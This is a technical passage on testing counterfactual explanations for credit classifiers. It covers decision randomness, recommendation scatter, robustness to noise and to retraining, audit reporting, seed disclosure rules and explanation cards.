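Mayne and colleagues examined this by giving Llama 3.3 70B the income task in 50 wordings at temperature 1.0. The decisions were stable except in a narrow region around the decision boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. Random decisions therefore can't explain most of the failures. In the main experiment, though, they stored only one decision per input, so an edit that would succeed half the time counted as either a success or a failure.

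*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) also found that unstable decisions are concentrated near the boundary. Small edits to French test questions turned some correct answers into incorrect ones. Depending on the model and the strength of the edits, between 63% and 97% of these changes occurred in the quarter of questions with the smallest gap between the two most probable answers.

Some randomness can remain at temperature 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can slightly change the calculations. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely, a tiny change can determine which one the model chooses.

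One remedy is to check each edit several times. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) used the majority of three answers in some experiments to reduce noise. This helps most with decisions that are already fairly stable. Taking the majority of three raises an edit's chance of producing the target decision from 90% to 97%, but only from 60% to 65%.

Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each prompt and measured how often a behaviour occurred. In one case, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed two variables, it did so in only 1 of 30. Repeated sampling can measure a partial change in behaviour that checking a single response would miss.

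### Separating the two sources of randomness

To separate randomness in the edit from randomness in the decision, a tester has to repeat each step while keeping the other fixed:

1. Classify the original input about 30 times in separate conversations. If the decision isn't stable, report that input separately, because different runs might be explaining different decisions.
2. Start every edit conversation with the same recorded decision, and request about 30 edits.
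3. Check each edit several times in new conversations, and record how often the model gives the target decision.
4. Count an edit as valid if this share is above a threshold chosen in advance, such as one half, and calculate the variance of the valid edits' distances.

Identical edits need only one set of checks, but each copy still counts as a run when calculating the variance.

In this invented example, a model has produced five edits of one refused loan application, and the tester has checked each one ten times.

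| Edit | Distance | Accepted | Share $q$ | $q(1-q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

If each acceptance counts as 1 and each refusal as 0, the law of total variance splits the variance of all 50 results:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{decision: }0.132}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(q)}_{\text{edit: }0.108}=0.240$$

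About 55% of the variation in validity comes from the decision, and the rest comes from differences between the edits. With ten checks per edit, the estimate of the decision part is about 10% too low on average, and multiplying it by 10/9 corrects this.

With a threshold of one half, edits 3, 4 and 5 are valid, and their distances have a mean of 0.187 and a standard deviation of 0.081. Once the tester has fixed which edits count as valid, this spread comes only from the edits. With only one check per edit, the mean could have been 0.148 if all five passed or 0.220 if only the last two did, so random decisions would have changed the measured distances even though the edits were the same.

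The tester can measure the remaining variation from the server by sending the same requests several times at temperature 0. The requests should specify a dated version of the model, because the provider might otherwise replace the classifier during the test.

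## When distances agree but the recommendations change

Suppose a classifier refuses every application inside a circle of radius 1.0 and accepts every application outside it. For an applicant at the centre, every point on the circle is a nearest counterfactual, 1.0 away. An explainer that picked one of these points at random would return a distance of 1.0 on every run, so the within-input variance and the excess distance would both be zero. Yet the recommendation might be to raise her income on one run, lower it on the next, and save more without changing it on a third.

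Real decision boundaries are rarely circles, but two different changes can easily leave an applicant about equally far from approval. If she could get the loan either by earning £5,000 more or by owing £5,000 less, the distances would agree even if half the runs recommended earning more and half recommended owing less.

### Measuring recommendation scatter

Recommendation scatter is how far apart the counterfactuals themselves lie. Let $c(i,r)$ be the counterfactual that run $r$ returns for input $i$, and let $\bar c_i$ be the average of the $R$ counterfactuals for that input. Under L2 distance, a natural formula is

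$$S_i=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lVert c(i,r)-\bar c_i\rVert^2$$

The scatter is the sum of the variances of the individual features. In the circle example, the average counterfactual is at the centre and every run's counterfactual is 1.0 away from it, so the scatter is 1.0. The squared distance between the counterfactuals from two independent runs averages twice the scatter, so they are typically about 1.41 apart.

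The scatter has a simple relation to the within-input variance. Let $\bar D_i$ be the average distance and $\bar\delta_i$ the average change, where a change is the counterfactual minus the input. The average squared distance equals $\operatorname{Var}_r(D)+\bar D_i^2$, but it also equals $S_i+\lVert\bar\delta_i\rVert^2$. Therefore

$$S_i=\operatorname{Var}_r(D)+\big(\bar D_i^2-\lVert\bar\delta_i\rVert^2\big)$$

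The term in brackets is never negative, because changes in different directions partly cancel when averaged. It is zero only if every run recommends a change in the same direction. The scatter is therefore at least as large as the variance. Even when the variance is zero, the scatter can be as large as the squared average distance, as in the circle.

In the earlier feature-scaling example, three runs changed income and savings by (3, 4), (5, 0) and (4, 3), in thousands of pounds. All three distances are 5, so their variance is zero. The average change is (4, 2.33), with a length of 4.63, and the scatter is $25-21.44=3.56$. Its square root is 1.89, so a run's recommendation is typically about £1,890 from the average. Variation in the savings change makes up 81% of the scatter, so the runs differ mainly in how much they change savings.

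The scatter depends on feature scaling, as the distances do. With few runs, it is better to divide by $R-1$. The average counterfactual is only a step in the calculation and shouldn't be given to an applicant. In the circle example, it is the centre, which the classifier refuses.

If which features change matters more than how much they change, one can compare the sets of changed features instead. The Jaccard distance between two sets is the fraction of the features in either set that are not in both. In the savings example, the first and third runs have a distance of 0, and each has a distance of 0.5 from the second, which changes only income.

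An explainer that always breaks ties the same way returns the same counterfactual on every run, even at the centre of the circle. The alternatives then appear only when something changes, such as the explainer, the input or the classifier.

### Different explainers for the same input

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans and colleagues give an example from the Adult census data. A classifier predicted that a 26-year-old widow earned less than $50,000, and they used ten counterfactual methods to look for changes that would reverse the prediction. Two versions of NICE changed only her capital gain, from zero to $8,614. DiCE raised it to $28,533 and changed her age to 50. SEDC left the capital gain at zero but changed her age, sex, education and marital status, and returned a never-married man whose relationship was listed as "wife". One method found no counterfactual.

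The full study covered 40 datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each. Brughmans and colleagues explained 200 inputs per classifier with the ten counterfactual methods and two other explanation methods, producing 192,000 explanations. They then measured how much choice these explanations give someone who wants to keep a feature out of an explanation or put one in.

The share of features that at least one counterfactual method left out averaged 99.6%. This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because short explanations leave out most features anyway. If all ten methods changed the same single feature out of 14, the figure would still be 93%. The share of features that at least one method changed is more informative. It averaged 62% for random forests and 63% for neural networks, so a provider could often cherry-pick which feature to blame, as it could with random seeds.

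Some disagreement is unsurprising because six of the ten methods are designed to return realistic records, while the other four are designed only to stay close to the input or change few features. But even those four often disagreed with each other. On random forests, an average of between 36% and 62% of the features that one of them changed were left unchanged by another. Disagreement varied widely across datasets but little across types of classifier.

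The study compares which features change, not how far the counterfactuals are from the input, so it doesn't show how often two methods give the same distance but different advice. One could measure that by comparing only pairs of counterfactuals whose distances differ by less than, say, 5%.

### Small changes to the input

An explainer that returns the same counterfactual for an applicant on every run may still return a different one if she rounds her income. With a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how much the distance and the counterfactual change.

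Let the weight vector $w$ have length 1, so that the score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ is the input's signed distance from the boundary, negative on the refused side. The nearest counterfactual is $c=x-f(x)\,w$. Suppose we add a noise vector $n$ to the input, and its $d$ entries are independent and normally distributed with variance $s^2$. The score changes by $w^\top n$, which has variance $s^2$ because $w$ has length 1. The boundary distance therefore also has variance $s^2$, as long as the noise is too small to push the input across the boundary.

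The new counterfactual is $c'=x+n-\big(f(x)+w^\top n\big)w$, so it has moved by

$$c'-c=n-(w^\top n)\,w$$

This is the part of the noise that runs parallel to the boundary. By Pythagoras, its squared length is $\lVert n\rVert^2-(w^\top n)^2$. The first term averages $s^2d$ and the second $s^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c'-c\rVert^2=s^2(d-1)$$

With $s=0.1$ and $d=101$, the variance of the distance is 0.01, but the expected squared shift of the counterfactual is 1.0.

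*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* contains a more general theorem that allows a different noise variance for each feature. If $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of these variances, the expected squared shift is $\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma)-w^\top\Sigma w$. With equal variances, this reduces to $s^2(d-1)$. The paper interprets the result as a "curse of dimensionality" for counterfactuals.

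The input moves too, which makes this less serious than it sounds. The expected squared length of the noise is $s^2d$, or 1.01 in the example, so the counterfactual moves slightly less than the applicant does. The recommended change also stays almost the same. It is always $-f(x)\,w$, so noise affects its length but not its direction. If the original advice was to raise income by £6,000 and savings by £8,000, the new advice might be £6,300 and £8,400. A test that compares different inputs should therefore look at the recommended changes as well as the counterfactuals.

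The paper's experiments show the same pattern. The experiments added noise with a variance of 1 to each feature and measured how far the counterfactual moved in L1 distance. The table gives the median shifts for softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes. The noise column is calculated from the number of features, since this noise has an average size of 0.80 per feature.

| Dataset | Features | Average L1 length of the noise | Shift of closest counterfactual | Shift of plausible counterfactual |
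|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.71 | 48.78 |

The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the inputs did. The plausible ones, which had to lie where training examples are dense, moved less on all three datasets, and the same was true for two other types of classifier.

On the wine data, the plausible counterfactuals shifted by less than a fifth of the noise. The density requirement probably led different inputs to nearly the same counterfactual. This makes the counterfactuals look stable, but the change needed to reach them depends more on where the input starts. The comparison doesn't include distances from the inputs, so it doesn't show how much larger a change this stability requires.

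#### How far a recommendation can jump

For a non-linear classifier, the counterfactual can move much further than the input. The same paper derives a limit that holds for any classifier. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs at most $\varepsilon$ apart, with nearest counterfactuals $c$ and $c'$. One way from $c$ to $c'$ goes through $x'$. Since $c'$ is at least as close to $x'$ as $c$ is, this route is at most twice the distance from $x'$ to $c$. That distance is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the boundary distance $b(x)$, so

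$$\lVert c-c'\rVert\le 2\varepsilon+2\,b(x)$$

In the circle example, applicants at $(0.01, 0)$ and $(-0.01, 0)$ are 0.02 apart, and both are 0.99 from the boundary. Their nearest counterfactuals, $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, are 2.0 apart, just under the limit of 2.02. This jump can't be detected from the applicants' distances to the boundary, because they are identical.

The limit also implies that recommendations can't differ much when the input is close to the boundary. This helps to interpret a result in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that counterfactuals are more consistent where data uncertainty is high, that is, where the classes overlap and even a well-trained classifier will make mistakes.

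Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten datasets, using the nearest training example with a different label as the counterfactual. They compared three measures of data uncertainty and averaged the rank correlations over 100 runs. With one measure, the correlation between uncertainty and counterfactual distance ranged from −0.45 to −0.89. With another, it ranged from −0.69 to 0.30, so the relationship was reversed on some datasets.

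These correlations concern the distance from an input to its counterfactual, not the distance between counterfactuals. They show that counterfactuals tend to be nearer to their inputs where classes overlap, at least by the first measure. If similar inputs have nearby counterfactuals, those counterfactuals can't be far apart, but the experiment didn't test whether similar inputs get similar recommendations. Two applicants very close to the boundary could still be advised to make small changes in opposite directions.

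#### Why one recommendation isn't enough

An explainer that returns a single counterfactual can't always give similar applicants similar recommendations without recommending much larger changes to some of them. Suppose a classifier uses one feature and rejects applicants with values between −1 and 1. If an explainer recommends −1 to an applicant at −0.9 and 1 to an applicant at 0.9, it has to switch sides somewhere between them, and two almost identical applicants on either side of the switch get counterfactuals at least 2.0 apart. The explainer could avoid the switch by always recommending 1, but the applicant at −0.9 would then have to move 1.9 instead of 0.1.

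*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a general impossibility result of this kind for explanations that assign a score to each feature. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) applies the same idea to counterfactuals. The problem arises when an input lies between two decision boundaries, even with exact solvers.

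Other jumps come from the search. Leofante and Potyka cite Slack and colleagues (2021), who showed that gradient searches can react strongly to small input changes. They also showed that someone can manipulate such explainers to give particular groups better explanations. Each applicant might still get the same answer on every run, so a test of within-input variance could miss the manipulation. Comparing applicants with nearly identical records would be more likely to reveal it.

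Leofante and Potyka's remedy is to return several counterfactuals. They first consider an explainer that returns every counterfactual whose distance is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. If $c$ is a nearest counterfactual for $x$, this explainer also returns $c$ for any input $x'$ less than $\varepsilon/2$ away, provided both inputs have the same decision. The proof takes two steps:

1. Going from $x'$ to $c$ by way of $x$ takes at most $d(x,x')+b(x)$.
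2. The boundary distance $b(x)$ is at most $b(x')+d(x,x')$, so $c$ is at most $b(x')+2d(x,x')$ from $x'$. This is less than $b(x')+\varepsilon$.

In the circle example, a tolerance of 0.1 would keep an applicant's nearest counterfactual in the set for every applicant within 0.05 of her. But each set would contain infinitely many points, too many for any applicant to use.

Their practical version starts with the nearest training examples that the classifier puts in the other class. From these, it selects examples that lie in clearly different directions from the input, and moves each one towards the input until it is just across the boundary. In their tests, it returned at most five counterfactuals.

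They compared this method with DiCE on neural networks by adding noise to an input and measuring how much the set of counterfactuals changed. For each counterfactual in one set, they found the nearest one in the other set, then averaged these distances in both directions. The table shows the L2 results for three datasets.

| Dataset | Distance from input: new method | Distance from input: DiCE | Change in the set: new method | Change in the set: DiCE |
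|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.52 | 1.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Air pollution | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Online news | 0.75 | 1.47 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

The new method's sets changed less than DiCE's on all three datasets, but its counterfactuals were also much closer to the inputs. Relative to the distance from the input, its sets changed as much as DiCE's on the diabetes data (17% for both) and slightly more on the air pollution data. The relative change was clearly smaller only on the news data, at 28% against 41%. If DiCE's runs also used different random starts, some of its change would have occurred without any noise in the input. Running DiCE twice on the same input would have shown how much.

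### Retrained classifiers

Retraining can leave an applicant's distance unchanged and still make her old advice insufficient. In an invented example, an applicant scores −5 and needs 0. The classifier gives income a weight of 3.9 and savings a weight of 4.0, so the nearest counterfactual under L1 distance raises savings by 1.25. Retraining swaps the two weights. The applicant still scores −5, but the nearest counterfactual now raises income by 1.25. If she has followed the old advice and increased her savings by 1.25, she scores −0.125 and the bank refuses her again.

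In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) measured how often counterfactuals become invalid when a model is retrained. For each of six datasets, they trained a neural network and generated counterfactuals for it. They then trained 100 more networks with different random seeds, and another 100 with one training example removed. In the worst case, removing a single example changed 94% of the decisions on the counterfactuals.

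Distance from the input was a poor guide to whether a counterfactual would survive, although one might expect more distant ones to survive more often. The table shows results on a German credit dataset for networks with new seeds. Black and colleagues developed the Stable Neighbor Search method to improve existing counterfactuals.

| Method | Average L2 distance | Share that became invalid |
|---|---|---|
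| Projected gradient descent | 1.02 | 61% |
| Projected gradient descent, then Stable Neighbor Search | 3.03 | 12% |
| Search that minimises L2 distance | 4.49 | 56% |
| Search that minimises L2 distance, then Stable Neighbor Search | 6.23 | 6% |
| Search in a generative model's compressed representation | 7.15 | 35% |

The search meant to minimise L2 distance returned counterfactuals more than four times as far away as those from projected gradient descent, yet they were almost as fragile. Black and colleagues fitted a straight line across all the methods to predict each counterfactual's invalidation rate from its distance. Distance explained between 1% and 17% of the variation, depending on the dataset.

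With a linear classifier, continuing straight across the boundary always increases the safety margin. A neural network's boundary can bend, so a point that moves away from one part of it may approach another. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with one hidden layer. They also note that stable counterfactuals tended to be further away than the minimum distance, so some extra distance seems necessary, but it has to be in the right direction.

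Stable Neighbor Search looks for a point near an existing counterfactual where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. To find one, it maximises the average output along a line from the origin to the candidate:

$$\int_0^1 \sigma(t\,x')\,dt$$

Here $\sigma$ is the network's output, which lies between 0 and 1, and $x'$ is the candidate. The supporting theorem covers only changes to the network's last layer, and it bounds how much the gradients can change, not how many counterfactuals become invalid. The evidence that the method works is therefore experimental.

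#### A score based on the classifier's output

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) uses a different way to identify counterfactuals that should survive retraining. It draws 1,000 random points around the counterfactual, with a standard deviation of 0.1 after scaling every feature to between 0 and 1. The stability score is the classifier's average output at these points minus the standard deviation of those outputs:

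$$\text{score}(x')=\operatorname{mean}(M)-\operatorname{sd}(M)$$

where $M$ stands for the classifier's outputs around $x'$. Suppose the outputs around one counterfactual average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while those around another average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The first scores 0.75 and the second 0.55. The second has the higher average, but it lies where the output varies a lot, perhaps because the boundary is near.

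The score uses the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs, not of counterfactual distances, so an explainer can do well on the score and badly on within-input variance, or the reverse. For example, an explainer that returns the same fragile point on every run has a within-input variance of zero but a poor score. Another that returns points at distances of 2, 3 and 4, all deep in the accepting region, has a large variance but excellent scores.

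The accompanying method, RobX, checks whether an existing counterfactual reaches a chosen score. If it doesn't, RobX moves it step by step towards training examples that do. The main test used classifiers trained on one half of the training data, then retrained on the other half with a changed setting.

On a dataset of home loan applications, only 15.6% of the counterfactuals from one simple L2 search stayed valid. RobX raised this to 99.9%, but the average distance rose from 0.16 to 0.55. Applicants would therefore have to change more than three times as much on average, although the paper describes the increase for such methods as slight.

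A simpler remedy, requiring an output of at least 0.7 instead of 0.5, did almost as well. It raised the validity of another search on the same data from 33.0% to 98.8% and only doubled the average distance, from 0.17 to 0.34, but it made the counterfactuals less realistic. For a third method, which already favoured realistic records, RobX increased validity from 89.4% to 100% and reduced the average L1 distance from 2.86 to 2.30, so robustness doesn't always require a greater distance.

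The paper also gives a guarantee for counterfactuals that are themselves training examples and have a score of at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is above 0.5. The probability that a retrained classifier refuses such a point is at most

$$\frac{V^2}{V^2+(\tau-0.5)^2}$$

The guarantee again uses Cantelli's inequality, here applied to the outputs of retrained classifiers at a fixed point. If the standard deviation of those outputs is at most $V$, then with $\tau=0.7$ the limit on the probability is 20% for $V=0.1$ and 5.9% for $V=0.05$. The guarantee also assumes that the average output after retraining is higher than the score. Checking either assumption requires retraining the classifier many times. The guarantee doesn't cover the points between training examples that RobX often returns.

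#### Separating the classifier's change from the explainer's randomness

A January 2026 study by Christodoulou and Sun compared about 100,000 counterfactuals with a low-noise baseline, using four types of classifier on six synthetic datasets and three real ones. On the synthetic data, they added noise to the features and flipped some of the labels. On two of the datasets with more features, a 25% fall in accuracy doubled or tripled the counterfactuals' shift from the baseline.

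Their results also show why a test has to account for the explainer's own randomness. The table gives the median shift for logistic regression on a two-feature dataset, relative to the size of the original counterfactual's feature values.

| Explainer | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| NICE | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| DiCE with random search | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.05 |

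At low noise, the counterfactuals from the exact solver and NICE hardly moved, so the boundary probably hadn't moved much either. DiCE's large shift at the same noise level must come mostly from its random search. Someone who ran only DiCE could easily have attributed the shift to the classifier.

Repeated runs can separate the two causes. If the explainer runs several times on the old classifier and several times on the new one, with independent seeds, the average squared distance between an old counterfactual and a new one is

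$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c_{\text{new}}-c_{\text{old}}\rVert^2=S_{\text{old}}+S_{\text{new}}+\lVert\bar c_{\text{new}}-\bar c_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

The first two terms are the recommendation scatter on each classifier, and only the last term reflects a change in the average recommendation. If the scatter is 0.4 on each classifier and the average squared distance is 0.9, then 0.8 comes from the explainer's randomness and 0.1 from the change of classifier.

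Even a real change in the recommendations isn't a fault in the explanation method if the classifier's decision boundary has moved. An applicant who is already following the old advice mainly needs to know whether the new classifier would accept her, which requires a separate test of validity.

#### Guarantees against a specified change

Christodoulou and Sun point to newer methods that try to guarantee this validity in advance. One limits each parameter of the classifier to an interval and looks for a counterfactual that accounts for this uncertainty. Another, from Stępka and colleagues (2024), gives a probabilistic guarantee for any type of classifier.

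The loan example from the start, with the rule $3a+4b-10\ge 0$, shows how an interval guarantee works. Suppose retraining can change each of the three numbers in the rule by up to 0.1. At the nearest counterfactual, $(1.6, 1.3)$, the score could fall by as much as $0.1\,(1.6+1.3+1)=0.39$. The counterfactual stays valid under every change within the intervals if its score is at least as large as the worst possible fall. Moving it about 0.08 further in the same direction, to roughly $(1.65, 1.36)$, achieves this and raises the applicant's distance from 1.0 to 1.08.

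Such a guarantee covers only the changes that the tester specified. In the tests by Kostrzewa and Zięba, far more counterfactuals survived small random changes to the parameters than survived retraining from a new random start. Such retraining can change a neural network's parameters completely, even if most of its decisions stay the same, so narrow intervals around the old parameters wouldn't cover the retrained network.

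## Reporting the result and judging a method

The variance of counterfactual distances can only be interpreted alongside several other figures. A report should include at least these:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Validity, with the number of failed runs | Leaving out failures can make an explainer look more consistent than it is. |
| Mean distance, with an interval | A small spread around a long distance still means demanding advice. |
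| Within-input variance, with an interval | This is the part of the spread that comes from the explainer, and a few runs estimate it poorly. |
| Best-known distance for each input | The mean distance minus this figure is the least the explainer can be overshooting on average. |
| Recommendation scatter | Runs can agree on the distance and still recommend different changes. |
| Validity after retraining | The bank may update its classifier before the applicant returns. |
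| Seeds for the classifier and the explainer | Without them, nobody can repeat the runs or check whether they agreed only because they shared a seed. |
| Feature scaling and distance measure | The same counterfactuals can have no variance under one scaling and a large variance under another. |

Kostrzewa and Zięba give an example of how a single score can mislead. ROAR-LIME designs counterfactuals to withstand changes to a local linear approximation of the classifier. On a wine-quality dataset, 93.1% of its valid counterfactuals stayed valid on average when the classifier changed. But only 72.8% of its counterfactuals were valid before the change, so only 67.8% of requests produced a counterfactual that was valid both before and after, compared with 82.0% for a plain nearest-neighbour search.

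Distances from different benchmarks are rarely comparable. Kostrzewa and Zięba divide each feature's change by its median absolute deviation and average over the features. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compare 14 explainers on 18 datasets, scaling numerical features to between 0 and 1 and using Euclidean distance. Both benchmarks include the home-credit dataset HELOC, but a distance of 0.4 on it represents a different amount of change in each.

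The model seed and the explainer seed need separate entries. Hwang and colleagues label each explanation with both seeds so that they can vary either one while keeping the other fixed.

### An audit of three methods

In this hypothetical audit, explainers P, Q and R each run 20 times on the same 50 refused applicants. P is deterministic. The shortest known counterfactual distance averages 1.2 over the applicants.

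| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-input standard deviation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Validity | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean distance of valid counterfactuals | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Mean distance minus 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Ranking by variance alone puts P first, Q second and R last. Ranking by excess distance reverses this order. On average, the changes P recommends are twice as large as the best known, while R's are only 8% larger. The true boundary may be closer than the best-known distance, but that would add the same amount to the excess of P and R, so R would still be ahead.

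Q's second place is doubtful because four in ten of its runs give the applicant no valid counterfactual. A bank might reasonably prefer P, which always returns one. Q's excess may also be larger than 0.7. Suppose Q succeeds on every run for 30 applicants and fails on every run for the other 20. If the 30 are the easier cases, with an average best-known distance of 0.9, Q's excess on them is 1.0.

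R's spread probably comes from occasional bad runs. Its figures are consistent with 86% of runs returning the best-known distance and 14% overshooting it by about 0.73. If so, the bank could run R three times per applicant and pass on the nearest counterfactual. All three runs would overshoot for only about one in 380 applicants.

#### The test that could change the verdict on R

R's counterfactuals are close to the applicants, so they may also be close to the decision boundary and stop working when the bank retrains its classifier. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's experiments, the method with the shortest distances was never the most robust to changes in the classifier. The most robust method was APΔS, which tests each counterfactual against small random changes to the classifier's parameters. On a breast cancer dataset, 94% of its counterfactuals still worked after such changes, but only 11% still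 worked after the classifier was retrained from a new random start.

You can't tell from the distance alone whether R is robust, because a counterfactual can be close and still robust. On HELOC, APΔS had a shorter average distance than the Wachter search (0.363 against 0.435), yet 94.7% of its counterfactuals survived on average, compared with 52.1% for Wachter.

The auditor should keep R's counterfactuals fixed and check them on classifiers retrained the way the bank plans to retrain its own. Kostrzewa and Zięba used 25 new versions of each classifier for every kind of change. Small parameter changes altered 0.95% of test predictions, while retraining on a resampled dataset altered 4.92%. A report should include the share of predictions altered, because surviving an update that changes almost none of them is weak evidence of robustness.

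Suppose 95% of P's counterfactuals stay valid after the bank's usual retraining, but only 50% of R's do. R would then be a poor choice for a bank that retrains every month, unless the bank promised to honour its earlier advice. Moving R's counterfactuals further past the boundary might fix this. Even if the move added 0.5 to every distance, R's mean would be 1.8, well below P's 2.4. The auditor would then have to repeat the retraining test.

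### Likely causes and next steps

The table below covers every combination of variance, excess distance and validity. The thresholds for high and low depend on the use. For the three invented methods, a standard deviation or excess distance counts as high if it is more than a tenth of the best-known distance, and validity counts as low if it is below 95%.

| Variance | Excess | Validity | Likely cause | Next step |
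|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | The search works on this classifier | Measure recommendation scatter and validity after retraining |
| Low | Low | Low | Runs stop just short of the boundary, or succeed only on easy inputs | Aim slightly past the boundary, and compare failures by input |
| Low | High | High | Every run makes the same error, or the explainer accepts longer distances to get realistic records (P) | Change the seeds, and compare with an exact solver that follows the same rules |
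| Low | High | Low | A time limit or poor search settings remove the difficult runs (Q) | Raise the limit, and rank failures last |
| High | Low | High | A few runs get stuck in poor local minima (R) | Keep the nearest of several runs |
| High | Low | Low | The search is unreliable, or the classifier's own decisions vary | Check each counterfactual several times, then add restarts |
| High | High | High | The search stops at the first valid point it happens to find | Continue the search after the first success, and undo unnecessary changes |
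| High | High | Low | The settings are unsuitable, or the code has an error | Test the explainer on a linear classifier, where a formula gives the distance |

These are starting points, and an average can hide how failures are spread across inputs. R's averages could be the same whether it worked perfectly on 40 applicants and badly on the other 10, or failed occasionally on all 50. The auditor should therefore also look at the figures for each input.

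### Rules for seeds and disclosure

Hinns and colleagues found that the randomness of a search can hide deliberate selection, so they recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance. Developers should let users control every seed and should remove hidden sources of randomness. Providers should disclose the full procedure, including all settings and the computing budget, preferably counted in search steps or classifier evaluations. If the method must be random, a policy should fix the seeds beforehand or require results that combine several seeds.

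The provider also needs to declare the distance measure before seeing any results. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job is refused a loan. One counterfactual changes her gender and raises her income to €28,000. Another keeps her gender the same but raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. The first changes fewer features, but the second is slightly nearer under a Euclidean distance on rescaled features (1.025 against 1.044). A provider who wants to hide the role of gender can choose Euclidean distance after comparing the two and claim to have been minimising it all along.

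Hinns and colleagues advise auditors to reproduce the declared runs and then vary the seeds and settings to see how much the results change. They also want regulators to agree on standards for each field. In banking, these would cover the permitted explainers, the criterion for choosing among counterfactuals, the features an explainer may change, and how to report the results.

A provider could try many seeds and report only the best, so it would be safer for the auditor to draw the seeds after the provider has frozen the classifier and the explainer's settings. The provider could still choose a favourable explainer, which is a good reason to have common standards as well.

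### Explanation cards

These rules help auditors, but an applicant mainly needs to know how much she can rely on the advice. In 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed adding this information to the explanation, in an "explanation card".

The example uses a German credit dataset. The advice on the card is for a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutsche Marks. Saving more is fine, and her housing and other loans make no difference, but the advice no longer holds if she opens a checking account. A new job or another dependant might also change the decision. According to the card, similar applicants would get the same advice if they are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 Marks in savings.

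These limits are easy to find in this example because the classifier is a decision tree. The thresholds on the path to a decision form a box, and everyone inside it gets the same decision. The box around the counterfactual shows how far the applicant can deviate from the advice. To find out who else could use the advice, the provider shifts this box back by the recommended change and takes its overlap with the box around the applicant. For a large neural network, finding a guaranteed box would require a verifier and could take much longer.

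#### When a counterfactual is informative

Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if some box around it contains only accepted points. It is "stable around the input" if some box around the applicant contains only people who are refused but would be accepted after making the same change.

In the first loan example, with the rule $3a+4b-10\ge 0$, the nearest counterfactual $(1.6, 1.3)$ has neither property. It lies exactly on the boundary, so every box around it contains refused points, and some applicants who start slightly lower would still be refused after making the same change. The point $(1.65, 1.36)$ has a score of 0.39, which drops by $7h$ if both features fall short by $h$. The advice therefore still works if each feature is no more than about 0.055 below its recommended value. A card could tell the applicant this tolerance.

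The formal argument for the cards builds on a definition from *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). Many classifiers could have made the prediction that someone receives. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how those classifiers could treat a random sample of other inputs. The paper proves that counterfactuals are uninformative if the classifier's score could be any differentiable function, but can be informative if there is a limit on how quickly the score changes.

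The paper on explanation cards proves a related result for classifiers with a continuous score: a counterfactual is informative if and only if it is stable or stable around the input. The proof treats a counterfactual as a single accepted point. A continuous score can pass through that point and still take any values on a finite sample of other applicants, so knowing the point gives no information about them. The card's box has volume, so random applicants can fall inside it, and the card rules out a refusal for those who do.

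Knowing that more savings never hurt isn't enough, because it covers only a line of points, and a random applicant has no chance of lying exactly on that line when features vary continuously. A proof that no counterfactual is closer than the one found would be informative, however, because it implies that the classifier refuses everyone within that distance of the applicant. An exact solver can therefore provide this information as well as a reference distance.

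A box can be "informative" and still be far too small to help anyone, so the card states its size. The card can't replace the audit, because an accurate card can still accompany bad advice. Method P, for example, could return a counterfactual twice as far away as necessary and surround it with a large box. The card also describes only the current classifier, so it doesn't guarantee that the advice will still hold after retraining.

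Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards might help companies comply with the EU AI Act. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to help the organisations that use them interpret the output. No user study has yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

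### Costs

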